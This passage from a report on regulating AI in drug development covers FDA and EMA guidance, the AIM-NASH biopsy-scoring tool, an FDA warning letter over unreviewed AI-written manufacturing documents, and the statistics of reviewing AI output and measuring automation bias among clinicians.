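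Some models have to stay credible for years. The raw materials or sensors on a production line may change, and some models adapt by themselves. The FDA therefore recommends a plan that states how often staff will check the model's performance and what will trigger a new test. The manufacturer may have to repeat some of the earlier steps after a change.

The draft received more than 100 comments, according to RAPS. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked the agency to distinguish between models with different levels of autonomy. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the guidance at the FDA and is now at the contract research company Parexel, told the health technology reporter Brittany Trang that the guidance was meant to be flexible, but that companies were reading it in the most conservative way possible. This is understandable because the draft doesn't say how accurate a high-risk model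 must be, and a company that doesn't know the required accuracy will tend to do everything the draft lists. The FDA's answer is to encourage companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early.

### How much evidence would Drug A need?

The FDA's examples stop at step 3, but some arithmetic shows what a convincing test of the Drug A model might involve. Everyone in the earlier trials stayed in hospital, so the sponsor knows who had the reaction. The sponsor can run the model on participants whose data were not used to build it, and count the reactions among those it classifies as low-risk.

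Suppose none of n low-risk participants had the reaction. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no reactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n when p is small. The sponsor therefore needs about 300 low-risk participants without a reaction to rule out a rate of 1%.

| Reactions among participants called low-risk | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
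|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 1% |
| 1 of 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |

One reaction among 300 people raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, although the observed rate is 0.33%. The sponsor would need about 475 low-risk participants, with no second reaction, to bring the limit back to 1%. If the model classifies 60% of people as low-risk, the sponsor needs 500 participants to find 300 low-risk ones. Many drugs have been given to fewer than 500 people before the largest trials begin.

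Even a 1% rate may be too high. If the sponsor sends 200 people home and the true rate is 1%, it should expect two life-threatening reactions outside hospital, with an 87% chance of at least one. The sponsor would need 3,000 low-risk participants to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

A clean record also means less if the reaction is rare. If one participant in 200 has it, then 300 people picked at random would include no cases about 22% of the time, so a useless model could pass by chance. The sponsor should therefore also check where the model placed the people who did react. If 20 people reacted and the model had put all of them in the high-risk group, that is good evidence that it can distinguish high-risk from low-risk people, but it might still miss up to about 14% of future cases.

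All these figures are valid only if the new participants resemble the old ones. If the new trial uses a higher dose or enrols older people, the limits no longer hold.

### The monitoring that should remain

Because of this uncertainty, the trial should not use the model alone to decide who goes home. The trial physician should be able to keep anyone in hospital, for example because they live alone or look unwell. The physician should not be able to send home someone the model classifies as high-risk, because the sponsor has no evidence that this is safe. People whose age or laboratory values fall outside the range in the model's data should stay in hospital automatically.

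A physician adds little by looking at the same baseline values as the model. An examination several hours after the dose is more useful because it can reveal early signs of a reaction that baseline measurements cannot show. If the earlier trials show that most reactions start within, say, eight hours, everyone should stay that long. This also reduces model influence, since the decision to send someone home would then depend on the examination as well.

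Participants who go home still need monitoring. A nurse can call them at fixed times, another adult can stay with them overnight, and they should be close to a hospital that knows how to treat the reaction. The sponsor should also write a stopping rule before the trial starts. If a participant has a serious reaction at home, all later participants should go back to inpatient monitoring until independent safety experts have reviewed the case.

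The sponsor could introduce the model gradually, as a hospital does with a silent run. The first 100 people whom the model classifies as low-risk would stay in hospital anyway. If none had a reaction, and they were comparable with the 300 from earlier trials, the upper limit on the reaction rate would fall to 0.75%. If several did, the sponsor would discover the problem while the patients were still in hospital and could be treated.

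### What the FDA and the EMA agree on

On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the EMA issued their ten principles of good AI practice in drug development, which Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, summarised as a risk-based approach over a product's whole life. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them:

1. human-centric by design
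2. risk-based approach
3. adherence to standards
4. clear context of use
5. multidisciplinary expertise
6. data governance and documentation
7. model design and development practices
8. risk-based performance assessment
9. life cycle management
10. clear, essential information.

Four of these directly concern human control. The first is that developers should keep AI in line with ethical and human values. Multidisciplinary expertise means involving people who understand the disease or the factory as well as those who understand the model. Performance assessment covers the whole system, including how people and the AI interact, which matches the FDA's request to test them together. Users need clear information because they cannot question an output without knowing what the model was built for and where it fails.

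The principles are much less specific than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. "Human-centric", for example, could describe almost any arrangement that includes a person. The principles also have little legal force. Crowell & Moring calls good records of where data came from "mandatory prerequisites" under the principles, but the FDA says only that developers "can consider" them. The FDA's description is the better guide, although other rules already require companies to submit accurate and traceable data.

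The EMA had gone into more detail in September 2024, in a reflection paper on AI across the life of a medicine. The paper also calls for a human-centred approach and makes the company applying for approval responsible for the models and data it uses. The level of scrutiny depends on the risk to patients and on how much the model affects a regulator's decision. For the late-stage trials that decide whether a drug works, the EMA expects companies to lock the model before the analysis and does not accept a model that keeps learning during the trial. Without locking, the people who approved a model could not be sure that the same model produced the results. The EMA also asks for human review of text from language models, because such text can be plausible but wrong.

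### AIM-NASH, a tool that both agencies accepted

One AI tool has passed formal review by both agencies. AIM-NASH, from the Boston company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. MASH was formerly called NASH, and PathAI (2025) now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist. The EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion qualifying the tool in February 2025, and the FDA (2025) qualified it in December. Both agencies call this their first qualification of an AI tool of this kind. Qualification allows companies to use the tool in any MASH trial that fits the agreed context of use.

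EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) limits the tool's context of use to helping a single central pathologist decide who can enter a phase 2 or phase 3 trial and whether the treatment has worked. The tool gives separate scores for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen liver cells, known as ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring, or fibrosis (0 to 4). The laboratory has to use one specific model of slide scanner.

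Drug companies wanted such a tool because pathologists often disagree about these slides. PathAI had different operators at three sites scan the same 150 cases, then compared the consistency of its tool's scores with the rate at which pairs of pathologists agreed.

| Feature | Agreement between two pathologists | Agreement of AIM-NASH across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 70% | 86% |
| Inflammation | 45% | 85% |
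| Ballooning | 56% | 91% |
| Scarring | 62% | 87% |

PathAI aimed to exceed 85% agreement, but only the result for ballooning did so clearly enough to rule out chance. The tool was still far more consistent than the pathologists. Because software can be consistently wrong, the company also had to compare its scores with a reference set by two expert readers, with a third to settle disagreements.

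On that test, readings with the tool were better than those of individual pathologists for inflammation and ballooning, and no worse for scarring and fat, within a margin PathAI had set beforehand. The FDA was more cautious, describing the results in its summary only as similar. The final study tested the tool as it is meant to be used, with pathologists reviewing its scores. The FDA's draft guidance recommends this kind of team test.

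PathAI trained the models mainly on slides from past trials, which 76 pathologists had marked with more than 116,000 annotations, and tested them on separate slides from trials of other drugs. The scoring model estimated how harshly or leniently each pathologist scored and removed that bias from its output. However, few slides came from livers with little or no scarring, and agreement across sites was only about 70% for the two lowest stages, based on 9 and 12 cases. All the validation data came from the United States.

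### How much can the pathologist change?

Both agencies require a pathologist to review the AI model's scores. The pathologist checks that the slide is good enough, looks for other abnormalities, and then accepts or rejects each score. The FDA says pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation".

The workflow limits that responsibility, however. If the pathologist's own score would be within one point of the tool's, the pathologist accepts the tool's score. If the difference is two points, a second pathologist reviews the slide, and if they still disagree, the first pathologist's score is final. Ballooning has only three possible scores, so a two-point difference occurs only when one score indicates no ballooning and the other is the maximum. The pathologist therefore has almost no power to correct the score for a feature on which experts often disagree.

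Many of these trials admit only patients with a combined score of at least 4 for fat, inflammation and ballooning, so a one-point difference can decide whether a patient is admitted. A pathologist who would have scored a patient 3 may have to accept that patient if the tool gives a 4.

The rule makes sense because if pathologists could change every score by a point, their disagreements would return and the tool would lose its main advantage. Random disagreement makes it harder to see whether a drug works. A steady one-point error by the tool would affect the treatment and placebo groups about equally, so the comparison between them would remain largely valid unless the drug changed the tissue's appearance in a way that the tool misread. The EMA advises companies to check whether the drug's apparent effect changes depending on whether they use the tool's scores or the human scores for rejected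 slides. This check would miss errors on accepted slides, so a company could also have pathologists score a random sample without seeing the tool's output.

According to the opinion, pathologists have so far rejected scores only in "negligible numbers". That could mean the tool is almost always right, but the two-point rule and automation bias would also produce few rejections.

The EMA's approval applies only to the locked version of the tool. A major change, such as training on many new slides, may require a new qualification. The agency has no simple procedure for smaller changes, so each drug company that uses the tool has to document them in its own application. PathAI has agreed to compare the tool's scores with expert consensus over time and to track how often they differ by one point and by two. The regulatory process for this one tool in one disease ran from the EMA's first advice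 in 2021 to the FDA's decision at the end of 2025.

### Why discovery is left out

The FDA's guidance would not apply to the software that found rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI program to find a protein to target, TNIK, and another to design molecules that would block it.

People made the decisions between these steps. Insilico's scientists chose TNIK from the candidates, chemists decided which molecules to make, and the team selected one after laboratory and animal tests. Regulators and ethics committees then decided whether to allow trials in people, and doctors decided whom to enrol. If the software had been wrong about TNIK, the likely result would have been a failed experiment or trial.

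In a phase 2a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly assessed safety. A similar proportion of patients in each group had side effects, although liver problems and diarrhoea led some to stop treatment. Lung capacity, the volume of air a patient can force out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

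This is encouraging but weak evidence. The plausible range was 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo, so the ranges overlap and the difference could be due to chance. By the same calculation as for Drug A, a side effect that none of the 54 people who received the drug had could still occur in about 5% of patients. Insilico began a phase 3 trial in September 2026, which will test whether the benefit is real.

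A randomised trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who do not, so it would expose an ineffective drug whether a chemist or a program had designed it. The trial of Insilico's drug is therefore an independent check on the software used to find it. Asking Insilico to prove that its target-finding model was credible would add little for patients, because nobody intends to approve the drug based on that model.

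The argument does not cover AI predictions of toxicity that replace laboratory or animal tests, because the first people to take a new drug depend on those results for their safety. The FDA's draft lists reducing animal studies among its examples of AI use, so such a model needs the seven steps even if the model that designed the drug did not. The same applies to a model that selects patients for the drug's trial or reads their scans.

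## Checking AI output in trials, safety monitoring and manufacture

Most of the AI in a drug company does routine work such as drafting procedures, reading patient records, tidying trial data and sorting side-effect reports, often thousands of times a month. The FDA's seven credibility steps do not cover tools that only save labour, so the general rules on manufacturing, trials and drug safety apply instead. Those rules make it fairly clear who is responsible for checking the output, but not how closely that person must check it. In April 2026, the FDA punished a drug maker for not checking AI output at all, the first time it had done so.

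### The Purolea warning letter

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. They found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and learned that the company sold its products without testing them for harmful microbes. According to FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company also told them it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. A specification sets the limits a product has to meet, and a master production record contains the instructions staff follow for every batch.

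The investigators pointed out that Purolea had never validated its process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The company replied that it did not know the law required this, because the requirement had never appeared in the AI agent's output.

The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a US rule on good manufacturing practice that makes a company's quality unit responsible for documents that affect a drug's quality. The quality unit is the department that must approve or reject procedures, materials and products. According to ISPE, a society for pharmaceutical engineers, Purolea's quality unit had not independently reviewed the AI-written documents before the company used them. The FDA did not object to using AI to write them. It told Purolea, which had already stopped production, that if it restarts, an authorised person from the quality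 unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

An FDA warning letter was the first to cite a drug maker for relying improperly on AI in its manufacturing duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). Only three earlier warning letters had mentioned AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

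Purolea is an extreme case, and its insects and untested products would have been serious violations even without AI. It is weak evidence of how a competent quality unit would handle AI-written drafts. But any company could make an error like the missing validation. A procedure can omit something the law requires even if every sentence in it is correct, and a reviewer who checks only what is written will approve it. The reviewer should start from the regulation, or from a checklist that a person drew up from it, and look for each requirement in the draft. Asking the same AI whether the draft is complete is not an independent check.

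### How far does "any output" reach?

Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later restated the requirement more strongly. He said that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output "before it can be acted upon", and the agency will treat over-reliance on AI as a violation (National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026)).

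Taken literally, this requirement would rule out much of the automation that the FDA encourages elsewhere. In the agency's Drug B example, nobody could clear the camera's result for every vial, and trying to would mean inspecting the vials by hand. The requirement makes more sense if it covers documents and decisions, such as a new procedure or the release of a batch. The quality unit would then approve the camera's model, the model's limits and the procedure for using it. The warning letter's examples of AI output are procedures and specifications, which supports this reading, but the FDA has not confirmed it.

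The National Law Review article suggests a standard under which companies could review less as a tool proves more reliable. Without one, it argues, quality unit staff have good reason to review everything, because they may have to answer for a violation and gain nothing personally from the time saved. The article also suggests that the FDA might set up a voluntary programme to assess such tools, as it already does for drug development tools like AIM-NASH. A shared assessment would spare companies from repeating the same tests, but it would not show whether a tool works with a particular factory's products and records.

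### Europe's draft Annex 22

*Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, would set more detailed rules for AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. EU inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates.

Under the draft, manufacturers could use only static, deterministic models for critical tasks. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used" for these tasks, but manufacturers could use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

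Deterministic models can still be wrong, but testing them is more informative. If a deterministic camera system accepts an image of a cracked vial in a test, it will accept that image every time, so engineers can find the fault and confirm that they have fixed it. A model that gives different answers to the same question may pass a test once and fail it the next time. The draft treats all language models as unpredictable, although CIOMS's expert group on drug safety points out that some, such as those that only classify text, are deterministic once training ends. The final text could exclude models based on whether their output varies, instead of whether they are language models.

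It is also unclear how the draft would apply to a company like Purolea with a working quality unit. A master production record directly affects product quality, so the draft may bar a language model from writing one, even if an expert checks every line. The FDA would allow a model-written record after that check.

Manufacturers would have to meet several other conditions that give people specific jobs:

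- An expert in the process describes the model's intended use and sets the pass mark before testing starts.
- The pass mark is at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
- Staff who have seen the test data do not train the model, or do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen them.
- Someone reviews which features drove the model's decisions, for example on a heat map, before approving the test results.
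- The company considers having the model mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low.
- Any change to the model, the process or the objects it inspects leads to a decision about retesting, and the company justifies any decision not to retest.

The second condition is hard to meet because many companies have never measured how well their own staff do the job. A better overall detection rate can also hide a worse rate for one kind of defect. Suppose inspectors find 85% of vials containing stray particles and 99% of cracked ones, while a camera finds 95% and 97%. In a batch with 90 particle defects and 10 cracks, the inspectors find about 86 defects and the camera about 95. But the camera misses three times as many cracks, which can let in bacteria. The draft allows separate pass marks for different kinds of defect, and companies should use them.

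### When the reviewer becomes part of the process

Under the draft, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person will review its output must include the reviewer's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. The company must also train the reviewer, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the reviewer's consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk and how thoroughly the company tested the model, the reviewer may have to check every output.

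Drug makers already monitor people who inspect vials by eye, giving them a set that contains known defects and counting how many they find. A company could monitor people who approve AI output in a similar way by adding a few items with known errors, and could also have a second person review some of the same items. A 100% approval rate does not show that a reviewer is working well, because someone who approved everything without opening the documents would have the same rate.

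The draft treats human review as a substitute for some of the testing. But testing shows reviewers where a model tends to fail, so a company that tests less asks more of its reviewers while giving them less to go on. This is reasonable when a reviewer can easily tell whether an output is right, for example when checking the batch number on a form, but not when judging the output takes as much work as producing it.

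Some errors show up only when reviewers look at many outputs together. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from the approved process. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then showed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk, although some should have been. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a deviation did not include words such as "sterile", the tool gave it a low or medium rating.

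This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the failure it describes is plausible, and more careful reading would not have prevented it. Someone has to compare the results by site, product and month, and ask why one group looks different. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

Annex 22 is still a draft. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, Bhandari reports. In 2026 the EMA's Brendan Cuddy said the review of those comments was complete, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. In February the EMA expected a final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

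The ban on generative AI in critical tasks may not remain in the final text. Many respondents wanted to use the technology, and the EMA held a workshop on it on 30 June and 1 July. The EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts, including how much human review is still necessary when automatic guardrails screen the output, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Until the final text appears, a manufacturer that plans to use a language model for critical work in Europe should assume that it may have to remove the model.

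### Trials

The main rules for running trials are in ICH E6(R3), a guideline on good clinical practice that the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in January 2025. It has no separate rules for AI, so the ordinary duties apply. A qualified physician has overall responsibility for medical decisions about participants. The sponsor validates its computer systems in proportion to the risk. It may change data that an investigator or participant entered only if it has a good reason, gets the investigator's agreement first and documents the change.

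Software that screens patient records for a trial can propose people who do not qualify or overlook people who do. The trial physician can catch the first error by checking the original record against the entry criteria, but nobody reviews the people the software overlooked. These omissions can distort the trial as well as slow it down. For example, software that reads scanned letters poorly may miss patients from small clinics that still send them. Staff should therefore check a sample of the people the software rejected, and compare their age, sex and clinic with those of the people it proposed.

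In data cleaning, software flags values that seem wrong and suggests corrections. If a blood pressure reads 12 in a column where most values are near 120, the software may propose 120. But the nurse might have meant 112 or 125, and only the clinic's original record can show which value is right. The software should raise a query and leave the value unchanged until the investigator answers. A person also needs to approve the cleaning rules before anyone knows which participants received the drug. Otherwise the team could, even unintentionally, query bad results more often in one group than in the other.

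Companies can also use AI to extract information from doctors' free-text notes. Canada's drug agency, which assesses drugs for public reimbursement, expects qualified people to stay involved throughout. If an explainable method without AI gives robust results, the agency wants it to remain the main method (Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE*). The guidance does not apply to trials, but the same extraction errors can occur there.

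Reports drafted by language models need two kinds of review because the models can both invent information and omit it. A medical writer can expose inventions by tracing each number and reference in the draft back to a table or publication. Omissions cannot be found by reading the draft alone, so someone also has to take the full list of deaths and serious side effects and look for each one in the draft. Crowell & Moring describes review by a qualified person who can judge both accuracy and completeness as the legal backstop for AI-generated evidence.

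European regulators are preparing more specific rules. According to the June minutes, the EMA and national regulators expected a mature draft of a new annex on computer systems in trials by late 2026 and planned a workshop on AI in clinical development for early 2027.

### Side-effect reports

Errors in safety monitoring also differ in how easily staff can find them. If software marks a non-serious report as serious, a safety physician reads it and loses a few minutes. If it marks a serious report as non-serious, the report may sit unread in a queue for weeks. The company may then miss an early sign of danger and the 15-day reporting deadline that applies to many serious cases.

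The CIOMS group recommends that people review a high proportion of a tool's output at first, then gradually review less as the tool meets performance measures that the company chose in advance. If performance drops, people should review more. For instance, if software has missed serious cases, staff could check every report it classified as non-serious until they understand the fault. After a change to the software, they should concentrate on the kinds of report it affects. A company that wants no human involvement in a safety process should justify this with a risk assessment.

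The group's advice depends on knowing how well the tool performs, and test results can overstate this. Serious or unusual cases are rare, so developers often add extra ones to the test set. For example, if a tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 95% of its flags are correct when half the test reports should be flagged, but only 27% are correct if 2% of reports should be flagged in daily use. Staff who planned their workload around the test result will have far more false flags to check than they expected.

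A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If reviewers check 300 reports and find no dangerous error, the same calculation as for Drug A rules out only an error rate above about 1%. A company that receives 50,000 reports a year could still have 500 dangerous errors.

The CIOMS group's advice is not binding. The EMA plans to consult in the second quarter of 2027 on its own question-and-answer guidance for AI in drug safety. When it surveyed regulators and companies about what the guidance should cover, they rated human oversight the most critical topic.

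### Full review, sampling and review by exception

Companies have three basic ways to check a stream of documents. They can read all of them, a random sample, or only those that meet some criterion for concern. The invented example below compares these methods for 1,000 side-effect reports in which software has filled in the standard fields from letters and emails.

Suppose 40 of the reports contain an error and five of those errors are dangerous, such as a death recorded as a recovery. A reviewer needs six minutes per report and notices 80% of the errors in the reports they read. The exceptions are all reports that mention a death, a birth defect or a stay in hospital, plus those where the software had low confidence. These 150 reports contain 28 of the 40 errors, including four of the five dangerous ones.

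| Method | Reports read | Hours | Errors missed, of 40 | Dangerous errors missed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 1 |
| Random sample of 10% | 100 | 10 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Exceptions only | 150 | 15 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Exceptions, plus 10% of the rest | 235 | 23.5 | 17 | 1.7 |

The figures are averages over many such batches. Full review finds the most errors, but it takes 85 hours longer than reading only the exceptions and finds just 0.8 additional dangerous errors. A company might well accept the extra work for a new drug in its first year on sale, when a few reports could reveal an unknown danger. The extra work would be hard to justify for a medicine that millions of people have taken for decades.

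Full review also loses its advantage if the reviewer gets tired or careless. The CIOMS group notes that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, and in full review 96% of the reports are correct. If this reduced the share of errors that the reviewer notices from 80% to 50%, full review would miss 20 errors, 2.5 of them dangerous. It would then catch fewer dangerous errors than reading the exceptions and take almost seven times as many hours. With these numbers, full review catches more dangerous errors only if the reviewer notices more than 64% of them. A company that uses full review therefore needs to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

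Review by exception works only if its criteria pick out the reports that contain errors. If the software records a death as a recovery with high confidence, neither its confidence score nor a search of its output for deaths will flag the report. If only one of the five dangerous errors fell among the exceptions, the method would miss 4.2 of them. The criteria should therefore be applied to the original letters and emails, not to the fields the software filled in. CIOMS's experts suggest that a company could also run an independent model alongside the main one and have people read the reports on which the two disagree. Two products built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so the second should be a different kind of program where possible.

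Random sampling finds few errors, but it can show that the error rate has changed. At the usual error rate, a reviewer who reads 100 reports will notice about three errors on average, and will notice seven or more in only about 4% of batches. If the error rate triples, that figure rises to about 86%. The company could therefore stop relying on the software and read the whole batch whenever the reviewer notices seven or more errors. A company should normally use both sampling and the exceptions, because sampling is a way to supervise the software and the exceptions protect individual patients.

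A stopping point helps only if enough people are available to read the rest of the batch, which would take more than 75 hours. The CIOMS group expects AI to shrink safety departments and leave them less experienced, much as moving the work offshore has done. It recommends that companies include AI in their plans for keeping essential work going when a system fails. Those plans should name the people who would do the reading.

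Different documents need different levels of review. Specifications and master production records are few, and one mistake in them affects every batch, so an expert should read each one in full. If a company writes 40 a year and each takes three hours to check, that is 120 hours of work, a small burden compared with a recall. Side-effect reports are so numerous that reviewing the exceptions and a sample will usually work better than having tired reviewers read every report. For a camera that inspects vials, people should test the model and measure samples from each batch. Under the FDA's current wording, however, a quality unit that reviews only a sample of its AI-written procedures is taking a legal risk.

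### When the regulator uses AI

Regulators also have to check the AI output their own staff use. In June 2025 the FDA gave its employees a language-model assistant called Elsa, which can summarise side-effect reports and compare drug labels. Some employees soon told CNN that it had invented studies. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, responded that staff did not have to use it. In December 2025 the agency added AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks, also optional for staff and with human oversight.

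Making the tool optional protects a reviewer who distrusts it, but it doesn't protect patients if another reviewer trusts it too much. A reviewer who misses a safety problem in an application affects more people than one careless company. What the FDA demanded of Purolea would be a reasonable minimum for the agency's own work. When a decision depends on AI output, a named, qualified person should check that output against the original data and record the check in the file.

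European regulators are also adopting AI to gain insight and efficiency, according to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), a software vendor's analysis of that report, describes a shift from adopting AI to applying it in practice and notes the March 2026 expansion of a tool called Scientific Explorer. If national authorities came to rely on the same tool, a blind spot in it could mislead all of them at once, so a second authority's opinion would be a weaker check on the first.

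Regulators are at least sharing information. The EMA and the FDA have a joint working group on AI in drug safety, with Japan and Canada as observers, according to EMA (2026). In November 2026, the committee that runs PIC/S backed a new circle of AI experts for inspectors, according to a news item published alongside Pütz, in *AI in the GMP Environment*. Inspectors will need that expertise because a signature on an AI-written record shows that someone approved it, but not that they read it.

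## Finding out whether people catch the AI's errors

A hospital or drug company can test the people who check AI output by giving them outputs it already knows to be right or wrong, much as drug makers test vial inspectors. It needs to count both the wrong outputs they accept (over-reliance) and the right outputs they reject (under-reliance).

### An acceptance rate that looks healthy

Suppose a tool makes 500 recommendations, of which 450 are right and 50 are wrong. Clinicians accept 40 of the wrong ones and reject 45 of the right ones. They have caught only 10 of the 50 errors, but they have accepted 445 of the 500 recommendations, or 89%, which looks sensible for a tool that is right 90% of the time.

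They have also made the results worse. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right answer, and rejecting a right output always leads to a wrong one, the clinicians and the tool together are right in 415 cases, or 83%. The tool alone would have been right in 90%.

| Reviewer | Outputs accepted | Errors caught, of 50 | Right outputs rejected, of 450 | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
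| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Rejects every tenth output without reading it | 90% | 5 | 45 | 82% |
| The clinicians in the example | 89% | 10 | 45 | 83% |
| Catches every error and rejects nothing else | 90% | 50 | 0 | 100% |

In the example, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects every tenth output without reading it have the same acceptance rate, and the clinicians do barely better than the one who doesn't read.

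The 83% figure is a simplification, because a clinician who rejects a wrong drug may choose another wrong one, and one who rejects the right drug may choose another that works just as well. As well as counting acceptances, the tester should record the final decision and have an expert judge it.

### Planting the errors

A drug company can test its reviewers by adding invented side-effect reports to the normal queue, as long as someone removes them before they reach the safety database or a regulator. A hospital cannot show a surgeon a false screw path during a real operation, but it can test surgeons using old scans at a workstation, with some of the software's plans shifted by a few millimetres, or recorded operations with some of the labels in the wrong place.

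A test with only a few planted errors gives an imprecise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch two of ten, the true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. If they catch 10 of 50, it could be from 10% to 34%. Planting many errors in a short time will make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss rare errors more often than frequent ones. It is better to spread the errors out. The safety officer who approves 400 coded terms a day could receive two planted errors daily, which makes 50 in five weeks and adds only half a percent to the work.

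The planted errors should resemble the tool's own past mistakes, including its omissions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security that reviews this research, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Videos with wrongly coloured ducts test only for errors of commission, so the set also needs videos in which the software has left a bile duct unmarked.

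Staff should know that planted errors exist, but not when they will appear. If managers use the results to punish people, staff will look for planted errors instead of real ones.

### Did the AI mislead the reviewer?

A reviewer who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. To separate the two cases, the tester records the reviewer's own answer, then shows the AI's answer, then records the final one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer together with the sources it cited, and could change their mind. The researchers used two measures:

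- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the physician began with a wrong answer and the tool was right. Physicians switched to the tool's answer in 110 of 171 such cases (64%).
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the physician began with the right answer and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of 48 such cases (65%).

Ideally both would be 100%. The tool raised the physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. But the study's counts imply that the tool was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance, because the physicians rejected the tool's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one 17 times. The questions came from public test sets that may have been in the model's training data, so its lead over the physicians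 might be smaller with real patients.

A safety department could run the same test on 100 old reports in an afternoon or two. The results would show managers whether staff mostly reject the AI's correct answers or accept anything it suggests. These are different problems, and an acceptance rate would not distinguish them.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Training does not reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from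 ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The physicians who received faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Those given faulty advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group.

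The effect on a doctor who read a faulty recommendation was probably larger than the average effect, because the scores cover all six cases and three of them came with sound advice. If the faulty advice lowered scores only in the other three, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The average also includes participants who never saw the advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it was not enough to prevent the drop in scores.

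Other recent studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This improved 29 assessments and worsened 38, so the rate of automation bias was about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which only 12 observations (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from wrong AI advice.

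Both rates use all the assessments as the denominator, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The clinicians in the example above accepted 80% of the AI's errors, but by this method their automation bias rate is only 8%, because they accepted 40 wrong outputs out of 500. A very low rate may mean that the reviewers are careful or that the AI is seldom wrong. A hospital that receives such a figure from a vendor should ask how many outputs were wrong and how many of those the reviewers accepted.

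Published rates would be hard to transfer even if everyone counted the same way, so a department has to measure its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

### Earlier evidence from image readers

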